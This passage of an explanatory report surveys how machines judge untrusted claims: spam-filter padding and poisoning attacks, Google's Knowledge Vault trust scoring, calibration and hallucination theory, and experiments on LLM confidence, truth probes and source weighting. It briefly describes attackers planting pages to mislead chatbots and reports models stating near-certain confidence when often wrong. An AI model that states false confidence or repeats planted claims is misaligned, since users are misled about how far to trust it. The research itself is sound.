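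The Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues matches the theory best, because it accepts measurements and proofs as plain facts, and these could serve as the checked items that rule out the mirror image. Those facts would help most with claims that have measurable consequences. If the only evidence about a bribe is what a few people with a stake in the matter said, the design has the same limits as any other learner.

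## Spam filters and web-scale fact extraction before language models

Engineers were applying Bayes' rule to untrusted text long before chatbots existed. From about 2002, popular email filters used it to estimate whether a message was spam, and by 2014 Google was using related methods to estimate whether 1.6 billion statements that its programs had extracted from web pages were true. Spammers changed their messages to get past the filters, whereas the errors in the extracted statements were mostly accidental, and some were introduced by Google's own software.

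### How a filter weighs words

A naive Bayes spam filter treats each word of a message as evidence. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described one trained on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 ordinary messages from his own mail. The program counts how often each word occurs in each group and turns the counts into a probability that a message containing the word is spam. A word that occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the ordinary mail would get 200/210, or 95%. Graham counted ordinary occurrences double to reduce the risk of losing real mail, which lowers the probability to 200/220, or 91%.

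When a message arrives, the filter combines the spam probabilities of the fifteen words furthest from 50%. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a probability of 97% and "sexy" 99%, or odds of about 32 to 1 and 99 to 1, so a message containing both has odds of 3,200 to 1, or 99.97%. "Perl" and "python", two programming languages, had 1% each, or 1 to 99. Adding both to the message cuts the odds to about 1 to 3, or 25%. Graham's filter blocked only messages above 90%, so the message would reach his inbox.

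The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) lists this as one of two simplifications. The other is that a message is equally likely to be spam or not before the filter reads it. Words in a message are not independent, because one person usually writes the whole message, and someone who writes "sexy" is more likely than most to write "sex". The filter therefore makes the same mistake as a receiver who counts copied sources separately, and few of its scores fall between the extremes. A score of 99.97% does not reliably mean that 99.97% of such messages are spam. But the filter only has to put messages on the correct side of a threshold, which requires discrimination rather than calibration.

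Graham's first filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spams and blocked none of about 4,000 legitimate messages. An improved version missed 4 of about 1,750 spams in a month. By then it had blocked 5 of about 7,740 legitimate messages, but Graham did not trust this 0.06% rate because the sample was so small. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* reports that a Bayesian filter on another mailbox reached 95% accuracy within a day and nearly 99% after two months.

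These results came from enthusiasts reporting on their own mail, and an earlier filter did much worse. Pantel and Lin's 1998 Bayesian filter caught 92% of spam but wrongly blocked 1.16% of real mail. Graham did not rerun the filter, but he suspected it did worse mainly because it ignored message headers, which record where a message came from and how it travelled. Pantel and Lin had also trained it on only 160 spams.

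### Padding with innocent words

Spammers responded by padding their messages with harmless words to offset the ones that marked them as spam. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers, then calculated how much padding would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. A spammer had to add 900 or more common English words to get that much past the naive Bayes filter, but about 110 words were enough if they were common in news reports and rare in spam. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived could manage with about 30 words, but finding them took some 62,000 tests.

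Lowd and Meek then padded spam with words found by such testing. The naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam than before with one word list and 87% less with a better one. A second kind of filter, which calculated its probabilities differently, blocked almost no spam. After the researchers retrained both filters on 5,000 newly labelled messages, including padded spam, both blocked as much as before the attack, to within 1.5%.

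That test favoured the filters, because the retraining and test messages were padded with words from the same lists. It shows that a filter can recover from an attack it has seen, but a new word list would presumably work until somebody labelled messages that used it. Lowd and Meek said they assumed, and hoped, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

Retraining also gives spammers another way to attack the filter, since it learns from messages they wrote. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews an experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training data. The filter began treating those words as signs of spam and blocked more real mail. In one test, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%.

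Graham-Cumming attacked a spam filter that retrained on its own classifications, with no user to correct it. He needed 341,700 junk messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat, as long as filters retrained regularly and spammers could not find out which messages got through.

### What feedback and identity added

Probability let the filters combine weak clues, including ones that nobody had thought of. Graham had spent six months writing rules by hand. Looking for the word "click" caught 80% of his spam, but he could not catch the last few percent without blocking more real mail. With the statistical filter, he found that "ff0000", the code for bright red text, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word.

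However, padding defeated both of Lowd and Meek's probabilistic filters. Both recovered once they had new labels, so the feedback mattered more than the choice of statistical model. The feedback was also unusually good, because spam is mail that the recipient does not want. A click on "delete as spam" therefore settles whether a message is spam, and the filter never has to determine whether the message's claims are true.

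Spam filtering also came to include checks on the sender's identity. Graham's filter used the headers as evidence, and he also recommended accepting mail from any address the user had written to. But a spammer can forge the sender's address, so mail providers adopted standards for authenticating senders. Under one of them, SPF, the owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Under another, DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check.

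A spammer can register a domain and authenticate it too, so neither standard shows that a sender is honest. They do let a provider keep a reputation for each domain that other senders can't easily use. A spammer whose domain gets a bad reputation must start again with a new one that has no good record. The early filter experiments came before most of this, so they do not show how much of the later success was due to authentication.

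### Facts written by hand and facts extracted by programs

Readers' clicks can't establish facts such as where a politician was born. The Semantic Web, a scheme for publishing data in formal languages, relied on people to encode such facts. Website owners can still do something similar with schema.org, a shared vocabulary of labels that lets them mark "7/3/1962" as a birth date. Google also had Freebase, a database of facts that people had largely entered or checked by hand. It was reliable but had many gaps. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) reports that 71% of the people in Freebase had no place of birth listed and 75% had no nationality.

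Knowledge Vault was Google's attempt to fill the gaps in hand-encoded knowledge by statistical extraction. Programs read ordinary web pages and turned sentences, lists and tables into triples, such as (Tom Cruise, birth date, 3 July 1962). This produced far more triples than hand-encoding, but they were far less accurate. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, a companion paper by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, describes 1.6 billion triples from over a billion pages. Of the triples they could check against Freebase, only about 30% were correct.

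Hand-written labels were no more reliable once a program had to interpret them. Of the checkable triples from schema.org-style labels, 28% were correct. A label can mark text as a name, but a program still has to work out which person the name refers to.

### TruthFinder and copy detection

In 2007, Yin, Han and Yu published TruthFinder, an influential method for scoring web facts and websites together. It runs a loop much like Dawid and Skene's. A site's trustworthiness is the average confidence of the facts it gives, and a fact's confidence is one minus the probability that every site giving it is wrong. If two sites with 90% trustworthiness give the same fact, its confidence is therefore 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. TruthFinder also raises a fact's confidence when other sites give similar answers, lowers it when they give conflicting ones, and scales the scores down by a fixed factor because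 sites copy one another.

Yin and colleagues tested TruthFinder on author lists from online bookstores, where it beat simple voting, but its probabilities were less useful. Dong and colleagues left it out of the comparison in their companion paper because it gave almost every triple a probability close to 1.

A fixed discount for copying applies equally to sites that copy everything and sites that copy nothing. The copy detection method that Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava first published in 2009 instead checks each pair of sites for shared mistakes. Their test covered 877 bookstores, which form 384,126 pairs. A billion web pages would form about 500 quadrillion pairs, and Dong and colleagues ruled out comparing them all because it would take too much computation.

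Extraction also makes copy detection harder. If one program misreads a thousand pages in the same way, the pages appear to share a mistake that none of them made, and a copy detector would count this as evidence of copying. Knowledge Vault used a much simpler rule, counting each fact once per website. This prevents a blog from adding support for a fact by repeating it on several pages, but a fact that appears on ten websites with the same owner is still counted ten times.

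### How Knowledge Vault scored facts

Knowledge Vault calculated the probability that each triple was true from the number of sites it came from, how confident each extraction program was, and a prior learned from Freebase. The prior captured patterns such as that parents of the same child are often married to each other. In one case, the programs found two sentences hinting that the hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The probability was 14% on that evidence alone, but it increased to 61% with the prior because Freebase recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison.

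Across the whole collection, the prior raised the number of triples with a probability of at least 90% from about 100 million to 271 million, and a third of these were new to Freebase. Such a prior is good at catching absurd mistakes, but it would also make plausible lies look more probable. A false claim that somebody studied in his home town would get the same boost as the true claim about Richter.

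The probabilities were well calibrated in the team's own test, where about 90% of triples assigned a 90% probability were true. The test counted a triple as true if it was in Freebase and as false if Freebase had only other values for the same item. It left out triples on which Freebase had nothing, so it didn't measure calibration on the gaps that Knowledge Vault was meant to fill. When Dong and colleagues had people check a sample, the system ranked a true triple above a false one 87% of the time, compared with 96% using the Freebase labels.

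In the companion paper, Dong and colleagues also examined 25 false triples and found that only one was really on the web page. In the others, a program had misread the page, for instance by confusing the Broadway show *Les Misérables* with the novel. Repetition was poor evidence for the same reason, and even triples that came from 1,000 combinations of program and page were right only about 75% of the time. A system can do well on such data with almost no exposure to lies, so good calibration here is weak evidence of how it would handle dishonest websites.

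### Separating bad reading from bad sources

If extraction programs make most of the mistakes, counting all errors together will unfairly lower the scores of accurate websites. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) therefore estimated the reliability of websites and extraction programs separately. Its model first infers whether a page really makes a claim, and then whether the claim is true.

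They illustrate it with Barack Obama's nationality. Of eight pages, four give "USA", two give "Kenya" and two give no nationality. Five programs of varying quality read the pages and extract "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each, so a simple count is tied. On one of the "Kenya" pages, only a poor program reports "USA". Two much better programs, which each find 99% of what is on a page, do not report it. The model therefore divides the odds that the page says "USA" by about 99 for one of these programs and by about 94 for the other, and treats the report as a misreading.

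Once the model has determined which answer each page gives, it calculates how likely each answer is to be true. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, each wrong answer has a 4% chance of appearing on a page. Each page therefore multiplies the odds for its answer by 0.6/0.04, or 15. Four pages give "USA" and two give "Kenya", so their weights are 15⁴ and 15², which makes "USA" 99.5% likely.

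Copies could still overturn this result. If three more pages copied "Kenya" and were each given the same 60% reliability, its probability would rise from 0.4% to 94%. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that some websites scrape others and that copy detection did not yet work for billions of sources.

They ran the model on 2.8 billion triples and measured the Brier score of its probabilities (lower is better). They also tried setting the initial reliability estimates from Freebase instead of using the same default for every source.

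| Model | Default starting estimates | Starting estimates from Freebase |
|---|---|---|
| All errors lumped together | 0.131 | 0.063 |
| Source and extraction errors separated | 0.105 | 0.054 |

Separating the errors helped, but using facts from Freebase that people had already checked helped much more. Only 11.5% of the labelled triples were true, so always predicting 11.5% would score about 0.102. Without Freebase, neither model beat that, although a version that pooled small pages from the same site scored 0.090. In the model with separated errors, Freebase also reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from about 20 percentage points to 6. Some of this gain may be circular, because the team used labels from Freebase both to set the starting estimates and to score the results.

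The project produced trust scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The scores were almost uncorrelated with PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The team also manually checked 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy.

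Twelve of the 100 failed because too many of their facts were trivial. One Hindi film site, for example, mostly stated that its films were in Hindi. An attacker could also use trivial facts to easily build a good record before lying. The team proposed giving trivial facts less weight, but its experiments did not test the scores against deliberate manipulation.

### What a chatbot often lacks

Knowledge Vault stored each triple with the web address it came from and the program that had extracted it. If a site turned out to be unreliable, engineers could lower its score and recalculate everything that depended on it. Developers cannot do this for a site that was only used to train a language model. A chatbot that searches the web often has the addresses of its sources but no record of how reliable they have been.

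Triples also make disagreement easy to detect, because two different birth dates for one person conflict. In free text, a system must first decide whether two sentences make the same claim. Vydiswaran, Zhai and Roth point out in *Content-driven Trust Propagation Framework* that earlier fact-finding methods assumed structured data or accurate extraction, and that neither assumption holds as online text becomes less structured. Triples avoided this difficulty partly by leaving a lot out. They can record a birthplace, but they are poorly suited to a claim such as "the minister probably knew about the payment."

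Spam filters got quick corrections from users who knew whether a message was spam. A chatbot user can click a thumbs-down button, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject often can't tell that the answer is false. Spammers also had to send messages in bulk, which gave filters many examples to learn from, whereas an attacker trying to manipulate a chatbot may want only a single false answer about a company.

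Graham thought the greatest strength of personal filters was that they would all be different, so a spammer could not tune a message to get past his own filter and expect it to get past everyone else's. By contrast, millions of people use the same few chatbots, so an attacker can open an account and test a planted claim on the same model his targets use.

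## Measurements of calibration and of internal truth signals

Spam filters could work adequately with badly calibrated probabilities, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a company is solvent needs to know how far to trust the answer. Freshly pretrained language models have well-calibrated probabilities because of the same training penalty that leads them to repeat popular mistakes.

### Why predicting text leads to calibration

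Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a 70% probability on many two-choice questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Its average log loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering each 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining should find such easy improvements. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment that shifts all equally confident answers together can reduce its loss. They assume that training finds these adjustments, and support this with partial proofs and experiments.

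Free-form answers complicate calibration, because a model writes them one token at a time and can phrase an answer such as "Paris" in many ways. To lower its confidence in Paris, the model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected good calibration from a pretrained model that answers directly, but not from one that reasons at length and determines its answer only in the process.

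To test this, they asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, and the small ones were calibrated about as well as the large ones. On maths problems, pretrained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of their answers.

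These results all concern calibration to the text that follows the question. In the experiments, that text was the answer key of a trivia or maths dataset, so a model calibrated to the text was also calibrated to the truth. On the open web, a model can be calibrated to the text but not to the truth. In the Sydney example, 70% of writers give the false answer, so a perfect text predictor assigns it a probability of 70%. A test of ordinary trivia would not reveal this problem, because most texts get ordinary trivia right.

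### Splitting the Brier score

Statisticians split the Brier score into three parts, a method that *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies to language models:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation starts by grouping claims that received the same probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its claims that are true. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, so it is high when a forecaster separates true claims from false ones. Uncertainty is the overall share of true claims times the share of false ones, so it is the same for everyone tested on the same claims.

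The 100 claims from the start of this report, 20 of them true, show how the parts fit together.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 20% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Says 60% for true claims, 50% for false | 0.232 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.232 |
| Updates on the source (50% or 6%) | 0 | 0.042 | 0.160 | 0.118 |

The forecaster who says 60% or 50% has the worst total, but reading each 60% as 100% and each 50% as 0% brings the Brier score to zero. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that a user who sees the outcomes can make such corrections as the forecasts arrive. The user replaces each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the forecaster stated the same number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the full calibration error, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. Relabelling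 cannot fix poor resolution in the same way. The forecaster who always says 20% puts all 100 claims in one group, so the forecasts contain no information for telling the true claims from the false ones.

### Staying calibrated without knowing anything

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who sees past outcomes can stay calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days, even one that an opponent chooses to make the forecasts look bad.

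To stay calibrated against an opponent who controls the weather, the forecaster has to randomise. If the forecasts are predictable, the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Drawing each forecast at random prevents this, because the opponent may know the method and every past forecast but has to choose today's weather before today's draw.

A later review, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent. If the opponent must reveal his strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster can work out the chance of rain for each day and announce it, rounded to, say, the nearest percentage point. Over a long run these forecasts are calibrated, apart from the rounding. Since the forecaster can keep the calibration error this low against every revealed strategy,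 the minimax theorem of game theory implies that some randomised method will keep it equally low when the opponent reveals nothing.

A good calibration record therefore does not prove knowledge, and stricter tests of the same general type do not fix this. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that use a finite number of forecasts and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster can also pass any such test by randomising forecasts in a way suited to it.

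Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone, since it also rewards resolution.

The guarantee also depends on the forecaster learning the outcomes. A forecaster can easily check whether it rained, but it seldom finds out whether ministers took bribes. If it relies on newspapers for the outcomes, it will become calibrated to what they report, and an opponent who controls the newspapers can decide what it learns.

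### Why a calibrated model makes things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a language model that closely matches its training text has to produce plausible but false statements, or hallucinations, even if the text contains no errors. The argument concerns facts that follow no rule, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday.

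Suppose the training text contains 100,000 true statements of this kind, and 20,000 of them appear only once. A classic estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing takes the share of one-off statements, here 20%, as the chance that the next true statement will be new. A calibrated model therefore puts about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of them are true, and if there are a thousand false lunches for every real one, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In Kalai and Vempala's bound,

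hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − two small terms.

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as possible falsehoods outnumber facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound also needs an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over unseen facts. Without that assumption, the bound becomes uninformative for a very large body of text. The bound does not apply to facts that appear repeatedly or to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented book titles are not statistically inevitable, because real titles usually appear in many places.

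"Calibrated" here has the unusual meaning that the model produces statements at roughly the rate they occur in real text. A model that declines to say what strangers ate for lunch therefore counts as miscalibrated, even if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The theorem allows for a truthful assistant, but only one that doesn't match the frequencies of statements in real text.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then made models deliberately overconfident by repeating some training examples, sometimes as few as 5%. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, and language models fine-tuned this way on short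 biographies and similar text kept their accuracy.

Repetition made the models stick to the repeated statements, which helped because Miao and Kearns repeated only true ones. This result is a concern for untrusted text, where propagandists can repeat false statements.

### From misjudging statements to making them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions, and link the errors a model makes in writing to the errors it would make as a judge. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from real text and half falsehoods picked at random. The model serves as the judge, accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. The inequality is

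error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements it would accept and how often those statements occur in real text.

The proof works out how much false output each kind of misjudgement implies. If the model accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, it gives each of them a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least 10% of what it writes. If it rejects a tenth of the true statements in real text, a calibrated model must still give 10% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The true ones among them each have a probability of at most 1/E, so their combined probability is at most V/E, and the rest of the 10% goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 arises because truths and falsehoods each make up half of the statements being judged.

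For example, suppose the text always gives a birthday, and the model has no information about 20% of the people it writes about. It misjudges half of the dates for those people, or 10% overall, and doubling this gives 20%. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so subtracting V/E lowers this by about 0.3 points. A calibrated model will therefore give a wrong birthday at least 19.7% of the time.

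Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

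This account of the incentive is convincing, but it does not establish how much of any particular model's overconfidence comes from that incentive. The penalties also train a model to match its graders, so if the answer key contains a widespread falsehood, the scheme rewards the model for stating it confidently.

### How well calibrated are current models?

The best-known measurement dates from 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and published plots showing that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. After reinforcement learning, the match was much worse. Nakkiran and colleagues narrowed down the cause by comparing three versions of a small open model, Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one further trained to imitate written answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained on preferences between answers was not. The first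 two had learned by predicting text, so miscalibration increased their training penalty.

Most users never see these internal probabilities, so later tests mostly ask the model to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions covering spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, individual words from well-known books, and things only an eyewitness would know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Picking one of the four options at random and claiming 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing, including the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

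A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, but was apparently much better at knowing which answers were wrong. The scores are based on confidence in one's own answers, and a good score is easier to get for someone who is nearly always right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving 82.7% as its confidence every time. Its varying confidence improved on that by 28%. The volunteer got 70.5% right, would have scored 0.208 with a constant forecast, and improved on that by about half. This result comes from one person and 200 questions, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

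Newer models differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Roughly 21 of its 123 most confident answers to questions with clean evidence were wrong, and a user could hardly have told which ones because the model put nearly everything in the top confidence band. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated on clean evidence, but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

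Stated confidence can still carry some information on harder material. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and rate its chances on each. The model then attempted 87 of them. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that a conjecture it settled had a higher rating than one it did not settle in about 71% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. But these ratings concern the model's own abilities, and a proof can be checked without trusting anyone.

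A model's stated confidence also depends on things unrelated to whether the answer is true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. In small models, stated confidence may not help tell true from false. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

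### Do the probabilities fit together?

Coherence tests, unlike calibration tests, do not require knowing the answers, so they can be used on claims that nobody can check. Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. If a model gives 70% to each of many claims and 50% to each of their negations, its average probability is 60%, although exactly half of the statements are true.

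Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, built a set of 517 uncertain claims, each with a negation, a narrower version and a broader version. They asked GPT-4o directly for probabilities on 100 pairs of a claim and its negation. Each pair should add up to 100%, but 59% of the sums were off by more than 10 points. For Llama 3, a small open model, 94% of 400 sums were off by that much. GPT-4o gave the narrower claim a lower probability in only 66% of pairs, although adding a condition can never make a claim more likely. Asking the models to reason step by step barely helped.

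Those models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The test was also somewhat strict, because it counted a tie between a claim and its narrower version as a failure. But rounding can't explain failures of 10 points on most pairs.

Passing a consistency test would not show that a model's answers were true. If a model gives every falsehood 90% and every truth 10%, its probabilities still add up. As with the mirror image in the theory of unreliable sources, checking consistency can expose some errors but cannot show which of two consistent accounts is true.

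Consistency across related facts is more useful, at least as a sign of how stable a model's answer is. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, Qwen3-30B, on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, which counts as certainty by the usual measures. Adding misleading context to the prompts reduced its accuracy on the same questions to 33.8%.

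They suspected that the model had memorised the fragile answers without much related knowledge, so each question in their main dataset came with about eight neighbouring questions, such as ones about other stages of the same mathematician's career. A model's score on a fact is its success rate on the main question times the geometric mean of its success rates on the neighbours. For a fact with only two neighbours, a model that always gets the main question right and answers the neighbours correctly 90% and 40% of the time scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

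The researchers then showed four models messages from supposed fellow agents, some arguing for a wrong answer and others discussing the wrong person. For three of the models, accuracy dropped by 16% to 19% on the facts with the highest scores and by 26% to 29% on those with the lowest. For the fourth, a reasoning model, the drops were 11% and 23%. A separate training method that rewarded stable answers made newly learned facts about 30% less fragile.

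This fits the earlier argument that a lie about chemistry is harder to sustain than one about a private bribe, because chemistry is connected to so many other facts. The score is useful for research, but users can't calculate it for a doubtful claim because it requires the correct answers to the main question and all its neighbours. As more agents contradicted Qwen3, its accuracy fell even on the well-connected, high-scoring facts, from 90% to 80%, though it fell further on the low-scoring ones, from 76% to 60%.

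### Comparing a claim's likelihood under "true" and "false"

The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on more than whether the sentence is true. "The cat sat on the mat" gets a high probability even when it is false, and a true sentence full of rare names gets a low one. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to remove these other influences by scoring each claim twice, once after an introduction describing a factual statement and once after an introduction describing a false one. If the claim is three times as likely after the "factual" introduction, and half of all claims are true, Bayes' rule gives a 75% probability that the claim is true. Rare names lower both scores about equally, so their effect largely cancels out.

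The study tested 12 pairs of small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 48,680 simple statements in eight languages. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between probability and frequency.

| Language | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.778 | 0.231 |
| German | 0.121 | 0.708 | 0.240 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.601 | 0.246 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.581 | 0.248 |

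The models were best calibrated in the languages where they were worst at telling true statements from false ones, and Hindi had the lowest calibration error. In Hindi and Thai, their probabilities clustered around 50%. Such probabilities are well calibrated when half of the statements are true, but they are almost useless for telling which ones are true. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the models scored only slightly better.

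Even this calibration depended on knowing what share of the statements were false. When Srey and colleagues varied that share from 10% to 90% without supplying it to the method, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes. Supplying the true share reduced the error to as little as 0.04. A reader of untrusted web pages does not know what share of them are false, and an attacker can change that share.

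Srey and colleagues also improved the Hindi results without labelled Hindi data, by training a model to give Hindi claims the same scores as their English translations. For one model, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.705, which closed 44% of the gap to English. Because the method trains towards the English scores, it would presumably also carry English-language falsehoods over into Hindi.

The contrast has a related weakness, because a model learns from its training text what kinds of statement follow a promise of facts, and propaganda contains such promises too. If most of the claims presented as fact in that text are false, the contrast will favour false claims.

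### Reading truth from a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the thousands of numbers the network computes while processing a text, rather than its output. Researchers record the activations for statements they know to be true or false, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The simplest probes multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results, which amounts to finding a "truth direction" in the activations.

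Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Marks and Tegmark later found that simple truth directions often carry over from one set of plain factual statements to another. Srey and colleagues note that others have pushed activations along such directions to make a model's answers more truthful, which suggests that the models use this information rather than merely contain it.

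However, probes can fail to transfer even to simple negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes of Azaria and Mitchell's type on statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and the probes often did no better than chance. A probe that detected truth itself should still work when a statement contains "not". These probes had presumably learned to detect something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences, such as how familiar a combination of words is.

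Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided labels altogether by turning coherence into a training goal. Their probe gives a probability p to a statement and q to its negation, and training minimises

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. On average, the method was 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

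The formula has the same value when p and q are swapped, so it cannot be used to distinguish truth from falsehood without outside information. Any other property that a statement has and its negation lacks also satisfies the formula. One such property is being believed by a character in a story, and Farquhar and colleagues later showed that the method can detect a character's opinion instead of the right answer.

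Labels rule out many of these alternatives, but not the one that matters most for untrusted information, which is that the probe detects popularity instead of truth. Among statements about capitals and chemical elements, the true ones are also the ones most texts agree on, so a probe that detects truth and a probe that detects popularity would give the same answers. Researchers can tell the two apart only by testing them on claims that are widely believed but false, and they can build such a test only from falsehoods that somebody has already exposed.

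Probes may still be useful where a model's stated confidence is inaccurate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 finding by Miao and Ungar that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie in unrelated directions. A model could therefore contain a fair estimate of its chance of being right and still state 98% confidence. Reading the internal estimate would help in that case, but not when the model's only information about a small company comes from planted pages, because nothing in the activations could reveal that the pages were false.

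## Experiments on how models weigh a claim by its source

If every page about a small company is planted, the publishers' names may be the only clue that the claims are false. Researchers test whether models use such clues by asking a question, then asking it again with one claim attributed to a named source added to the prompt. They choose the claim, so they know whether it is true, and they can change only its source.

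### Learned answers against supplied text

The earlier *ClashEval* (2024) compared a model's own answer with one in a supplied text, but did not vary the source. When only the text was right, GPT-4o used the text's answer 90% of the time. When only its own answer was right, it kept that answer 33% of the time and switched to the text's wrong answer 61% of the time.

Claude Opus accepted correct text as often as GPT-4o did, but accepted wrong text only 31% of the time. If the text were correct for half the questions, 74% of the text answers that Opus adopted would be right, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. Opus presumably did better by comparing the text with what it had learned in training, which would not help it with a company it had never read about.

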